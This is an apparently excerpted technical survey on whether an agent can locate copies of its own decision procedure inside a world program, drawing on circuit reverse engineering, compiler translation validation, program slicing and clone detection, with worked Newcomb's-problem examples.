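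Sweeping treats every point as a function of the whole circuit's inputs, which seriously limits its ability to find copies. Suppose a predictor computes its own guess of what the agent will observe and feeds it to a perfect copy of the agent's circuit. If the guess is sometimes wrong, the copy's output won't always match the agent's, and the sweep will find no match. The problem is worse in a world program without inputs, where every point is constantly 0 or constantly 1, so a sweep that allows inverters would merge the entire circuit.

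Finding such copies requires cutting out a part of the circuit, treating the wires that enter it as free inputs, and working out what function it computes. Engineers do this when they analyse a chip without its design documents. They start from a netlist, a list of gates and connections with no indication of their purpose.

*Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that looks for adders, counters, memories and other standard parts in a netlist. For each gate, the tool lists every set of up to six wires that determines the gate's value. A gate has between 15 and 35 such sets on average, and many more if larger sets are allowed. Each set defines a small function, which the tool compares with a library of known functions.

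Nobody knows in advance which wire corresponds to which input in the library. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) notes that identifying a part requires finding the correct order of its inputs. Six inputs have 720 possible orders, and 16 inputs have about 2 × 10^13.

Signatures can eliminate most of these orders. A signature is a property of an input that doesn't depend on its name, such as how often the output is 1 when that input is 1. In the function "(a and b) or c", when c is 1, the output is 1 for all four combinations of the other inputs. When a or b is 1, the output is 1 for only three. In "(b and c) or a", only a gives four, so it must correspond to c in the first function. The other two inputs are interchangeable. *The Latch Correspondence Problem* uses the same kind of signature to match registers with unknown names.

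The tool then combines the small functions into larger parts. For instance, it groups a row of one-bit adders, each passing its carry to the next, into a multi-bit adder. It also looks for blocks that behave like a known part only in a certain mode. It uses a solver to check whether some setting of the extra wires makes the block match the reference part for *every* value of the main inputs. In the design of an 8051 microcontroller, this check found a block that adds, subtracts, rotates or negates numbers depending on its setting. The same check could find a predictor that contains the agent's decision procedure as one of several modes.

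Subramanyan and colleagues tested the tool on eight designs, where it identified the function of 45 to 93 per cent of the gates. They also analysed a commercial-scale chip with 375,090 combinational elements (gates and other parts without memory). Removing redundant parts such as delays reduced this to 168,730, and the tool covered 68 per cent of the remaining gates in just over two hours.

However, coverage only counts the gates that the tool assigned to some part. It doesn't measure how often the tool missed a particular kind of part, which we would need to know to search for copies. Coverage was lowest in designs with a lot of irregular control logic, because the tool relies on repeated patterns. A circuit that makes decisions may well look more like this control logic than like a row of adders.

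Subramanyan and colleagues argue that partial coverage is enough for detecting tampering, because recognising a few parts can alert an analyst to the rest. A search for copies needs more complete coverage, because missing one predictor can be enough to make the agent take both boxes.

*AppGNN* (2022) notes that matching against a library depends heavily on the library's size and quality. This matters less for an agent looking only for copies of itself, because its library needs just one function. But that function probably has far more than six inputs, so the agent would need another way to decide where to cut.

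In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) survey 187 papers and find that many methods for analysing netlists rest on unrealistic assumptions. Almost all assume a netlist without errors, and some assume that the analyst already knows the boundaries of each part or the order of its inputs. Only 18 of the papers had usable tools and testable results, and the reviewers reproduced the main results of seven. Most of the other attempts failed because data or evaluation tools were missing, so those failures don't show that the published results were wrong.

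### When no part computes the function

Optimisation can also remove the boundary altogether. *Functional Matching of Logic Subgraphs* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a circuit that computes a × (b + c), in which one part computes b + c. If a design tool rewrites the circuit as a × b + a × c, the output stays the same, but no part now computes b + c. If b + c were the agent function, testing every part of the rewritten circuit for exact equivalence would find no copy.

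Zheng and colleagues therefore use a looser criterion, under which a circuit contains a function if at least one equivalent circuit has a part that computes it. They exclude circuits with redundant gates, because otherwise one could add any function to any circuit and cancel out its effect. They trained neural networks to recognise this relation and to mark the smallest region of the circuit that contains the function.

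After a design tool had rewritten the circuits, 95.0 per cent of the matches the detector reported were correct (its precision), and it found 94.0 per cent of the true matches (its recall). After the tool had also converted the circuits to the standard cells of a real chip, the figures were 93.5 and 92.6 per cent. Earlier methods that compare structure did about as well as guessing. The regions the detector marked had an average score of 91.3 per cent for overlap with the correct ones, where 100 is a perfect match. But the test circuits were of moderate size and had only one output each, and the method assumes that the function occurs only once.

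Precision would also be much lower in a real search. The test used about as many matching pairs as non-matching ones, and the non-matching pairs used random other circuits, not near-copies. Its figures imply a false alarm for about 5 per cent of non-matching pairs. If only one candidate in a thousand were a copy, there would be roughly 50 false alarms for every copy found. An exact checker could normally weed these out, but when no part of the circuit computes the function, it has nothing to check until someone rewrites the circuit.

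## How does translation validation show that a rewritten program behaves the same?

Compilers do most of the rewriting of ordinary software. They translate source code into machine code and try to make it faster. A compiler can have millions of lines of code, so proving that it never makes a mistake is usually impractical. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed checking each run of the compiler instead, which they called translation validation. After every run, a separate tool tries to prove that the output behaves the same as the input. According to *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), they demonstrated the method on one program, translated from a language called Signal into C.

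A predictor may well run a compiled version of the agent's own code. Translation validation could then confirm that the compiled version is still a copy of the agent, even if nobody has verified the compiler.

### Matching a loop with its optimised version

Suppose an agent bids in n auctions, and its bid in auction number i is g·i + 3. A compiler might replace the function on the left with the one on the right, because addition is usually faster than multiplication:

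```
def bids(g, n):              def fast_bids(g, n):
    out = [0] * n                out = [0] * n
    i = 0                        r = 0
                                 v = 3
    while i < n:                 while r < n:
        out[i] = g * i + 3           out[r] = v
                                     v = v + g
        i = i + 1                    r = r + 1
    return out                   return out
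```

Since n can be any whole number, no amount of testing can prove that the functions match. The example simplifies one from Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, who uses a simulation relation for such proofs. This is a list of matched points in the two programs, with equations that must hold whenever the programs reach them:

| Point in `bids` | Point in `fast_bids` | What must hold |
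|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | g and n are the same in both |
| Loop test | Loop test | g and n are the same, i = r, g·i + 3 = v, and the two lists are equal |
| Return | Return | The two lists are equal |

To check the relation, the tool assumes the equations at one pair of points, follows both programs to the next pair, and tests whether the equations there hold:

1. From the start to the loop test, i and r become 0 and v becomes 3. Both lists contain only zeros, and g·0 + 3 is 3.
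2. From the loop test back to itself, i = r means that either both programs go round again or neither does. They write the same number in the same place, because g·i + 3 = v. Then i and r grow by 1 and v grows by g, and g·(i + 1) + 3 does equal v + g.
3. From the loop test to the return, neither program changes its list, so the lists are still equal.

These three checks cover every n by induction and also show that one function halts exactly when the other does. Circuit checkers use the same kind of induction to match registers, but here the relation also contains arithmetic. If the tool left out g·i + 3 = v, the second check would fail even though the functions are equivalent, so most of the difficulty is in finding the right equations.

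A compiler could output the relation to explain what it changed. A wrong explanation would do no harm, because the tool checks it. Necula's tool worked without this help. It used simple heuristics to match the branches and loops of the two programs, then worked out which equations the proof needed. He tested it on the GNU C compiler as it compiled large programs, including the Linux kernel, and compilation took about four times as long. For most optimisations the tool rarely failed to prove a correct translation, but for some it raised such false alarms in about 10 per cent of functions.

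### Drawing both programs as one graph

Another approach simplifies both programs and checks whether they become identical, much like comparing normal forms in a typed language. Tristan, Govereau and Morrisett (2011), in *Evaluating Value-Graph Translation Validation for LLVM*, draw the two functions as a single value graph. Each node is a value, with arrows to the values from which the program calculates it, and the two functions share any nodes that are the same. One of their examples compares these two pieces of code, where `<< 1` doubles a number by shifting its bits one place to the left:

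```
x1 = 3 + 3               y1 = a * 6
x2 = a * x1              y2 = y1 << 1
x3 = x2 + x2
```

At first x3 and y2 are different nodes. One rule replaces 3 + 3 with 6, so both sides share the node a \* 6. A second rule replaces any x + x with x << 1. This makes x3 and y2 the same node, which proves they are always equal.

Branches and loops need special nodes. For a branch, the node records the condition and both possible values. For a loop, one node represents the series of values a variable has over successive passes, and another selects the variable's value when the loop ends.

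No set of rules can rewrite every pair of equivalent programs into the same form, so Tristan and colleagues chose rules that imitate the compiler they were checking, LLVM, which many programming languages use. Their tool turns x + x into a shift because LLVM tends to do the same. Imitating the compiler keeps the work roughly proportional to what the compiler changed, and a function with tens of thousands of instructions often needs only a few dozen rewrites. But the tool can miss a match if its rules don't cover a change. The two bidding functions, for example, would need an extra rule because one graph has a multiplication where the other has a running total.

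Tristan and colleagues tested the tool on 12 C programs, after LLVM had applied a series of seven optimisations. It validated about 80 per cent of the functions overall and close to 90 per cent of those in the database SQLite, but they had used SQLite to develop the rules. Checking the 5,745 functions of the GCC compiler took 19 minutes. Even without any rules, the tool validated about half the functions in which LLVM had removed repeated calculations, because a value graph leaves out variable names and much of the order of instructions. Some functions failed validation because LLVM had relied on facts that are built into it but not into the tool, such as that the length of an unchanged string stays the same.

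Some translation validators prove equivalence only for runs that finish without an error. If the original function loops forever, such a tool might validate a rewritten version that returns a number, although the two aren't extensionally equivalent.

### Sending the comparison to a solver

The tool Alive2 (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compares the original and optimised functions using an SMT solver, a program like a SAT solver whose formulas can also involve arithmetic and memory. Alive2 translates both functions into formulas, and the solver searches for an input on which the optimised function does something the original doesn't allow. This method needs no separate rules for each optimisation. Alive2 reads LLVM's intermediate language. LLVM translates C, Rust, Swift and other languages into this language before optimising them.

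The formulas have to be finite, so Alive2 unrolls each loop up to a fixed number of passes and ignores every run that needs more. If the bound is eight passes, Alive2 would accept a version of `bids` that gets the first eight auctions right and the ninth wrong. A higher bound catches more errors but makes the formulas larger, so more comparisons run out of time or memory. Some optimisations also require a higher bound. If the compiler combines 32 passes into one, Alive2 has to unroll the original loop 64 times to cover two passes of the new one.

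This means Alive2 can sometimes validate functions that differ, whereas the two earlier tools may fail to recognise a correct translation. Lopes and colleagues accepted this because they wanted no false alarms, which suits compiler developers, who want every reported bug to be real. An agent looking for copies can treat a positive result on a function with loops as a proof only if no run can exceed the bound. A predictor with a small step limit would meet this condition.

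### Refinement instead of equivalence

In Necula's original example, the variable g is stored in memory, and a program that writes past the end of the list might overwrite g. Many C compilers ignore this possibility, as does Necula's tool, because the C standard leaves the behaviour of such a program undefined, and a compiler may assume that undefined behaviour never happens.

Integer overflow is another example. Suppose a C function takes a 32-bit signed integer x and returns 1 if x + 1 > x, and 0 otherwise. The comparison is true for every x except the largest, 2,147,483,647, for which the sum is too big to store. Since C leaves signed overflow undefined, a compiler may replace the function with `return 1`. Without that optimisation, a typical processor would wrap the sum to a large negative number, and the function would return 0 for that x.

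An equivalence checker that used the processor's arithmetic would reject this optimisation although it is legal. Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, explain that they check refinement because compilers often change the meaning of code in ways the language permits. A new function refines an old one if it shows only behaviour that the old one allows. In LLVM there are three main cases:

- If the old function does something immediately undefined, such as dividing by zero, the new one may do anything.
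- If the old function returns "poison", LLVM's marker for results such as an overflowed sum, the new one may return any value, but it must not do anything immediately undefined.
- If the old function returns an ordinary value, the new one must return the same value.

Refinement is the same as equivalence if a program has no undefined behaviour and makes no arbitrary choices. Otherwise it holds in one direction only. For example, `return 1` refines the comparison, but not the reverse, because the comparison can produce poison.

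Two programs can therefore refine the same source code and still behave differently. If the agent runs an unoptimised build of the comparison and the predictor runs an optimised one, both are correct translations. But they return different results for 2,147,483,647, so the predictor isn't quite a copy of the agent. To detect this, a checker has to compare the two compiled programs directly, since overflow has a definite result in machine code.

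Refinement can also be easy to establish where equivalence is undecidable. The program P from the proof of Rice's theorem runs a machine M and then calls the agent, so it is a copy only if M halts. But LLVM can mark a loop so that running forever without any visible effect is undefined behaviour. Suppose the loop that runs M has this mark and no visible effects. Then the agent refines P whether or not M halts, and an optimiser may delete the run of M. A predictor compiled this way would be an exact copy of the agent, even if its source code wasn't.

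### How often the solver finishes

Alive2 is good at finding compiler bugs. Lopes and colleagues ran it on LLVM's test suite, which includes about 36,000 functions that test the optimiser. It reported 121 violations of refinement, of which 15 came from errors in Alive2 or from tests that were supposed to fail. They reported 47 bugs to LLVM's developers, and 28 had been fixed by the time the paper appeared. They also picked 36 bugs at random from other people's reports, and Alive2 detected 29. One of the seven it missed appears only after about 65,000 passes through a loop.

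Proving that functions match was harder. Lopes and colleagues compiled five applications with strong optimisation and compared functions before and after the steps that changed them, with a limit of one minute for each call to the solver. Added up over the five applications, the results were:

| Outcome | Pairs of functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | 5,364 | 22% |
| Refinement violated | 84 | 0.3% |
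| Out of time | 5,472 | 23% |
| Out of memory | 462 | 2% |
| Contains a feature Alive2 doesn't support | 12,840 | 53% |

Alive2 validated 47 per cent of the pairs it supported. Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5 per cent. These comparisons were fairly easy, since each pair consisted of two versions of the same function, separated by one optimisation or a short series of them.

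### Down to machine code

Programs run as machine code, and a predictor may be available only in that form. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) compared the C code of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), with its finished machine code. The C code already had a proof of correctness, but a compiler bug could still have made the running kernel wrong. Sewell and colleagues translated the C code and the machine code into a common language and used SMT solvers to compare them one function at a time. For most loops they used induction over matched points, so their proofs hold for any number of passes.

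| | Optimisation level 1 | Optimisation level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Failed | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

Nearly all the abandoned pairs contained operations that control the hardware directly, which the earlier proof about the C code hadn't covered either. Most of the 18 failures happened because the compiler had restructured a loop and the tool couldn't find matching points in it. Such points may not exist, for example when the compiler moves a write to memory from before a loop to after it, so that the two programs' memories differ throughout the loop.

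Where matching points existed, the tool usually needed few attempts to find a relation. It proved 33 of 43 loops with the first relation that passed a quick preliminary check. The other ten took 15 attempts on average, and one took 84.

The proofs depended on knowing which compiled function corresponded to which source function, and on the calling convention, the rules for where a function's arguments and result go. At optimization level 2, the compiler broke these rules for some functions, for instance by dropping unused arguments, so Sewell and colleagues had to treat those functions as parts of their callers. They also made small changes to the kernel's source code so that the proofs would work, but an agent usually couldn't change a predictor's code this way. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* describes a later version of the tools for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

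Some other validators need less information about the compiler. *Foundational Refinement Proofs* describes Dynamo, which compares the unoptimised LLVM code of a C function with optimised x86 code from any of three compilers, without hints from the compilers. Lin, Kasampalis and Adve, in *A Translation Validation Algorithm for LLVM Register Allocators*, validate the step that decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, whatever method the compiler uses. *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation* (2024) compares C with assembly code and matches the points where the two programs reserve and release local memory. Kasampalis, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Language-parametric compiler validation with application to LLVM*, propose a validator that isn't tied to one pair of languages. It would be useful for an opponent written in a foreign programming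 language, which Soares and Fallenstein had asked about.

### Language models as translators and proof writers

People can avoid Alive2's bounds by writing proofs in a proof assistant, but this takes a lot of skilled work. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, give much of this work to a language model. Their tool, Trivet, divides a refinement proof into cases and settles the routine ones itself, including those where the original function's behaviour is undefined. The model tries to prove the remaining cases in the proof assistant Lean, while a parallel process prompts it for a counterexample. Lean checks the model's output, so the model's mistakes waste time but don't lead to a false verdict.

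Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 LLVM rewrites. It proved all 74 correct rewrites and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. Alive2 validated 20 of the 30 correct rewrites that had no loops and used numbers of a fixed size, and ran out of time on the other ten. Trivet's proofs also covered rewrites for numbers of any size, and some loops without a limit on the number of passes. However, the loops came from a restricted class, and each test was a single compiler rewrite, which is a much smaller problem than comparing two whole agents.

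Language models can also translate programs. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) compares C programs with Rust versions after translating both into LLVM's intermediate language. *No More Translation at Runtime* (2026) uses a language model to translate machine code from one type of processor to another, and combines this with verification of the assembly code. These cases resemble the search for copies more than ordinary compilation does, because a language model doesn't follow a fixed list of rewrites that a validator could imitate, although the validator is still given which program came from which.

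### Copies that nobody derived from the agent

Translation validation seems well suited to a predictor that has compiled the agent's source code, especially if the compiler optimised it only lightly. If the predictor published a simulation relation along with its code, the agent would only have to check the relation, which is much easier than finding one. *Foundational Refinement Proofs* presents a similar arrangement for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, where the validator produces a certificate that others can check by machine.

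An independently written predictor is a different matter. Suppose its programmer never saw `bids` and wrote this:

```
def other_bids(g, n):
    out = [0] * n
    r = n - 1
    while r >= 0:
        out[r] = g * r + 3
        r = r - 1
    return out
```

`other_bids` returns the same list as `bids` but fills it from the other end. After one pass, `bids` has written the first bid and `other_bids` the last. Necula's relations require the two programs' memories to match at every pair of points, so no pair of points inside the loops can be used. A proof by induction exists, but its equations have to describe what each list contains so far. Position j contains g·j + 3 for every j before i in `bids` and for every j after r in `other_bids`. A tool that looks for typical compiler changes would be unlikely to find these equations.

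If there are at most eight auctions, a solver can do a bounded check by unrolling both loops completely and comparing the eight bids. Solvers therefore seem the most promising of these tools for independently written copies, provided that the loops run only a few times and the arithmetic is easy. If the agent's calculation is long, the solver has to prove the whole match at once, as it does for circuits with no equivalent internal points.

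Someone also has to choose which two functions the validator compares. Alive2 takes two versions of one function as input, and the seL4 proofs started from functions that could be matched by their names and arguments. An agent reading an unfamiliar world program would have to propose the pairs itself and work out which of the candidate's variables hold the observation and the action.

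## Can program slicing separate out the part that makes a decision?

Program slicing can propose candidates for the part that makes a decision. A slice is the set of statements in a program that can affect a chosen value at a chosen point. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) presents slicing as a debugging aid, because a programmer who sees a wrong number in the output wants to read only the statements that could have produced it.

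Weiser forms a slice by deleting statements from a program. Whenever the original program halts, the slice must produce the same values at the chosen point. *Program Slicing*, a later survey by Binkley and Gallagher, gives the modern name for these slices, "executable backward static slices". They are executable because each slice is itself a program, backward because they trace influences back from a result, and static because they come from the program's text rather than from a run. A forward slice contains every statement that a chosen statement can affect.

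Slicing leaves far fewer candidates to test. Each line has only one backward slice for the value it computes, so a 100-line program has at most 100 slices, compared with about 10^30 possible selections of lines. The slice that ends at the prediction leaves out unrelated lines, however thoroughly they are mixed in.

### Slicing the Newcomb program by hand

Most slicers start from a program dependence graph, which Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren described in 1987. Horwitz and Reps explain how to slice with one in *The Use of Program Dependence Graphs in Software Engineering*. Each statement or condition is a node. A flow edge links a statement that sets a variable to any statement that may use that value, and a control edge links a condition to the statements it switches on or off. A backward slice consists of a chosen node and every node reached by following edges backward from it, while a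 forward slice follows the edges forward. Computing either slice takes time proportional to its size.

Here is the version of Newcomb's problem with `agent2()`, rewritten with one step on each line:

```
1   box1 = 1000
2   box2 = 1000000
3   prediction = agent2()
4   if prediction == 2:
5       box2 = 0
6   choice = agent()
7   total = box2
8   if choice == 2:
9       total = total + box1
10  return total
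```

Line 7 reads the contents of the closed box, which are set on line 2 or line 5. Line 5 runs only if the condition on line 4 holds, and that condition uses the prediction from line 3. So the backward slice from line 7 consists of lines 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 and the body of `agent2()`. It isolates the predictor and leaves out the agent's own move.

This slice produces 0 or 1,000,000 where the agent produces 2 or 1, so it is not yet a copy of the agent. The slice from line 3 is the one to test. Someone who didn't know which variable held the prediction could test all ten slices.

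The forward slice from the visible `agent()` call on line 6 contains lines 6, 8, 9 and 10. It omits the predictor, because no data flows from line 6 to lines 2–5 and the choice does not control whether those lines run. An agent that used this slice to decide what its action affects would conclude that it cannot affect the closed box.

That is the causal decision theorist's answer, and the definition of a slice explains why. For Horwitz and Reps, a forward slice contains the points whose behaviour would differ if somebody changed the expression at the starting point. The forward slice from line 6 therefore shows what could change if somebody replaced that one call and left `agent2()` alone. Slicing follows causal dependence inside the program, and neither `agent()` nor `agent2()` depends causally on the other, even if they always return the same action.

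Slicing finds code that the agent and the predictor share. In the original program, line 3 also calls `agent()`, so a forward slice that starts inside the body of `agent()` reaches both calls and includes the prediction. If `agent()` and `agent2()` are separate functions that both get their answer from a third, a slice that starts inside the third function also reaches both. The slice misses the predictor only if the code for the decision procedure appears twice in the program.

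In the original program, a backward slice from line 7 enters the body of `agent()`. If it then followed every edge, it would leave through both places that call the function and wrongly include line 6. Horwitz and Reps describe a two-pass method they developed with David Binkley to prevent this. The first pass moves up from a function to its callers but never down into a called function. It steps over calls by using summaries of which arguments can affect which results. The second pass moves down into called functions but never up to callers.

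### Why the smallest slice is out of reach

Weiser points out that no algorithm can always find the slice with the fewest statements, because that would require deciding whether different pieces of code compute the same function. The machine M from the proofs about Rice's theorem gives an example, in which n is the program's input:

```
y = 0
if halts_within(M, x, n):
    y = 1
output(y)
```

If M never halts on x, the first and last lines are enough to produce the output, but if M does halt, the slice must also include the condition and `y = 1`. A slicer that always found the smallest slice would therefore solve the halting problem.

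Practical slicers use only which variables each statement reads and sets, so they keep a statement such as `x = x + 0`, although it changes nothing. Weiser notes that arrays and pointers usually force slicers to make worst-case assumptions. If the world program simulates a computer, the simulated memory may be one large array. A slicer that treats this array as a single variable has to assume that every write can affect every later read, so the slice from one simulated prediction could contain nearly the whole simulation.

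An over-large slice still computes the right value, so a proof that it matches the agent is valid, though it may be harder to find. Suppose the predictor adds a 64-bit clock reading to its result and then subtracts it again. The slice includes the clock, and an equivalence checker has to show that the result is the same for all 2^64 readings. A solver might prove this quickly, but a method that compares the structure of the two slices would reject the match.

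A slice can contain too little. For example, in the program P from the proof of Rice's theorem, a backward slice from the action leaves out the run of M. This is harmless as long as the agent replaces only the slice's result and leaves the run of M in place.

### Static, dynamic and observation-based slices

Weiser's first slicer handled programs in FORTRAN. He took three slices of each of four programs, choosing variables that the programs print near the end:

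| Program | Lines | Average slice |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 15 | 15 |
| PH2B | 60 | 20 |
| TALLY | 67 | 25 |
| MAIN | 380 | 100 |

Almost every slice of the matrix program was the whole program, because nearly all its statements affect the product. Slices of a compact decision procedure would probably also contain almost all of it, which would help a search for copies because the aim is to extract the whole procedure. In a student's compiler with about 500 executable statements, every non-trivial slice included the same 115 statements, most of them from the part that reads the source text. Slices of a world program might all include the code that produces the observations, and a checker would then have to separate that code from the decision.

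Dynamic slicing looks at a single run and keeps only the statements that contributed to the value in that run. Observation-based slicing doesn't analyse dependence at all. It deletes some lines, runs the program again, and keeps the deletion if the observed value hasn't changed. Both usually give smaller slices than static slicing, but for a world program without inputs they can be too small. If `agent()` and `agent2()` both return 1, the slices for the winnings on line 10 are:

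| Kind of slice | Lines kept |
|---|---|
| Static, from the dependence graph | all ten |
| Dynamic | 2, 7, 10 |
| Observation-based | 2, 7, 10 |
| Smallest possible static slice | 2, 7, 10 |

The last three contain neither the prediction nor the choice. In this run the program never reaches line 5 or line 9, so the winnings are the 1,000,000 from line 2. If both programs returned 2, the dynamic slice would contain every line except line 2. A dynamic slice therefore depends on the decision the agent is still trying to make, and it can omit code that matters only under a different decision. The static slice seems right for counterfactuals, and its imprecision is an advantage, because the smallest slice would remove the predictor.

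Observation-based slicing makes more sense for a part of the program that takes observations. It could delete the clock reading from the earlier example after a few tests, but it could also delete a line that matters only for an observation the tests didn't include.

### Giving equal values the same number

Slicing shows what a value depends on, and value numbering uses similar information to show that two values are equal. A compiler gives each expression a number that depends only on its operation and the numbers of its operands, so two expressions with the same number always have the same value. Bowen Alpern, Mark Wegman and Kenneth Zadeck extended this from straight-line code to branches and loops in a 1988 paper, which University of Rochester's *SSA-based Program Analysis* reproduces. Their starting example is:

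```
B = A + 3
C = B * 5
D = (A + 3) * 5
```

C and D get the same number. If the last line were `D = A * 5 + 15`, they would still be equal but would get different numbers, because value numbering doesn't apply the rules of arithmetic. It is a sound but incomplete check for equality.

Loops make it harder to assign the numbers. Suppose J and K both start at 0 and a loop adds 1 to each. Proving them equal after a pass requires knowing that they were equal before it, so a method that merges values only after proving them equal never merges J and K. Alpern and colleagues instead start by treating all values with the same operation as equal, and split a group whenever the operands of its members belong to different groups. J and K stay in the same group throughout. They do the splitting efficiently with Hopcroft's algorithm for minimizing finite-state machines.

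### Partitioning a program by behaviour

Wuu Yang, Susan Horwitz and Thomas Reps built on this method in 1989 to merge separate edits to one program. In *A Program Integration Algorithm that Accommodates Semantics-Preserving Transformations*, they wanted to let one programmer change how the program computes a value while another adds code that uses the value.

Horwitz (1990), in *Identifying the Semantic and Textual Differences Between Two Versions of a Program*, summarises a partitioning algorithm which guarantees that any two statements it leaves in the same group have equivalent behaviour. This means that when their programs start from the same state and both halt, the two statements produce the same sequence of values. If one of the programs runs forever, one sequence is an opening part of the other.

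The algorithm first groups statements by operation and splits the groups by following flow edges, as Alpern and colleagues do. A second round splits them further by following control edges. The algorithm takes time roughly proportional to N log N for a graph of size N.

Suppose an agent observes a number x and takes both boxes if x + x is greater than 10. The world program contains the agent and four predictors:

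```
1   s = x + x              # the agent
2   both = s > 10
3   t = x + x              # first predictor
4   guess1 = t > 10
5   if z:
6       u = x + x          # second predictor
7       guess2 = u > 10
8   r = y + y              # third predictor
9   guess3 = r > 10
10  q = 2 * x              # fourth predictor
11  guess4 = q > 10
```

The second predictor runs only if z is true. The third applies the agent's rule to y, its own estimate of what the agent will observe. The algorithm splits the statements like this:

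| Stage | Lines that compute a sum or product | Lines that compare with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped by operation | {1, 3, 6, 8} {10} | {2, 4, 7, 9, 11} |
| After following flow edges | {1, 3, 6} {8} {10} | {2, 4, 7} {9} {11} |
| After following control edges | {1, 3} {6} {8} {10} | {2, 4} {7} {9} {11} |

Line 8 leaves its group because its data comes from y, and line 9 then leaves because it uses the result of line 8. Line 11 leaves because it uses a product instead of a sum. In the second round, lines 6 and 7 leave because they depend on the condition z.

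All four predictors compute the agent function, but the algorithm matches only the first with the agent. Lines 2 and 11 are equivalent, because x + x equals 2 \* x for every number, but the algorithm puts them in different groups. It never regroups statements once it has separated them, so if one operation early in a calculation differs, it misses every match that depends on that operation. It would also fail to recognise a predictor that simply tested whether x is greater than 5.

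By its own standard, the algorithm is right to leave out the second and third predictors, because line 7 sometimes produces no value and line 9 produces a different value from line 2 if the estimate is wrong. But the agent needs to find both. Using the groups from before the second round would recover the second predictor, although Horwitz states the guarantee only for the final groups.

### Comparing slices instead

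Another approach is to compare slices directly. If the backward slices from two statements have identical graphs, the statements produce the same values whenever both programs halt. Checking whether the graphs are identical takes time proportional to the size of the smaller slice.

Partitioning finds more matches within a single procedure than comparing slices does. The program in this section puts 1,000,000 in the closed box and then changes it to 0 if the prediction is 2. The original puts in either 0 or 1,000,000, depending on the prediction. If the prediction is an ordinary variable, partitioning can show that the box ends up with the same contents in both programs, because it adds a node after each branch to combine the possible values. Comparing the slices misses this match because their graphs are different.

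But slice comparison can handle function calls, which the partitioning algorithm can't. For programs with several functions, Horwitz and Reps compare slices that stop at the start of the function instead of continuing into its callers. If two such slices match, the statements produce the same values whenever their functions receive the same arguments, at least in the outermost call of a recursive function. This is much closer to the definition of a copy. If the agent and each predictor were separate functions of one argument, this method would find the first three predictors, including the one with the unreliable estimate, but would still miss the one that multiplies.

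### Finding duplicates without function boundaries

A world program might not put its predictors in separate functions. *Using Slicing to Identify Duplication in Source Code*, by Komondoor and Horwitz, describes a tool that finds duplicated code and marks its boundaries at the same time. They wanted to help programmers replace duplicates with calls to a single new function, which is very similar to replacing copies with a chosen action.

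The tool begins with two statements that have the same syntax, ignoring variable names and constants. It then slices backward from both in step, adding an earlier statement to one slice only if it can add a matching statement to the other, and stops where the code no longer matches. When it reaches a pair of matching conditions, it also takes one step forward to include matching statements that those conditions control.

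In the example with four predictors, the same steps would start at lines 2 and 9 and go back to lines 1 and 8. If x comes from a sensor and y from a forecast, the slices end there. The stopping point marks x and y as the inputs, which answers the question of which variable holds the observation. (The actual tool ignores duplicates with fewer than five nodes, so it would skip ones this small.)

Komondoor and Horwitz tested the tool on three Unix programs and four files from an IBM graph-drawing program. In a file from the Unix program bison, they had found four groups of duplicates by hand. The tool found all four, but in many variants: it reported 43 groups, of which 19 were variants of the four and 24 were uninteresting. In the IBM files, they turned 77 duplicates into shared definitions, and 17 of those had other code between their lines. A method that looks only for unbroken runs of lines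 would not find those 17 whole.

The tool took an hour and 33 minutes just to find pairs of duplicates in the 11,540 lines of bison, though Komondoor and Horwitz attribute the slowness mostly to their implementation, which ran in an interpreter.

Because the tool ignores constants, it would also pair the agent with a program that takes both boxes only if x + x is greater than 20. This is fine for programmers, who can make the constant an argument of the new function. But the two programs choose differently when x is 7, so an agent would need to run an exact equivalence check on every pair the tool reports. The tool also needs matching syntax, so it would find almost nothing to pair if `agent2()` reached its decision by a completely different calculation. A search that runs pieces of code on test inputs and compares the results doesn't have this limitation.

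## Can a copy be found when nobody says where to look?

An agent that reads an unfamiliar world program has to choose a fragment that might be a copy, guess which variables hold the observation and the action, and then test whether the fragment computes the agent function. Most equivalence checkers do only the last step. Slicers and tools that analyse unlabelled chips also propose candidates, but they rely on the structure of the code, and a predictor may be structured differently from the agent.

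### Counting the candidates

Suppose the world program has 1,000 statements and a candidate must be a sequence of consecutive statements. A thousand sequences start at the first statement, 999 at the second, and so on, which makes 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 candidates. If each candidate has five inputs of the same type, those inputs can be ordered in 120 ways, so there are about 60 million combinations to test. Testing each one on ten observations takes about a week at a thousand executions a second.

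If any selection of statements may be a candidate, a program with 1,000 statements has 2^1000 candidates, or about 10^301. If a billion computers had each tested a billion selections a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered fewer than 10^36. Even a complete search would tell the agent little, because some selections would probably compute the agent function by accident, although the program never runs those statements as a unit.

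### Searching the Linux kernel by running its fragments

Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel, in *Clone Detection Beyond Copy&Paste*, argue that independently written code with the same behaviour is unlikely to look alike, and that running the code is a promising way to find it. Jiang and Su (2009), in *Automatic mining of functionally equivalent code fragments via random testing*, had tried this on the Linux kernel. Jiang (2009), in *Scalable Detection of Similar Code*, describes their tool, EqMiner, in detail. It works like this:

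1. Cut each function into runs of at least ten statements.
2. Treat variables that a fragment uses without setting them as its inputs. Treat return values, and variables that it sets but doesn't use afterwards, as its outputs.
3. Run the fragments on the same random input and group those that give the same output.
4. Repeat with new inputs, and split any group whose members disagree.

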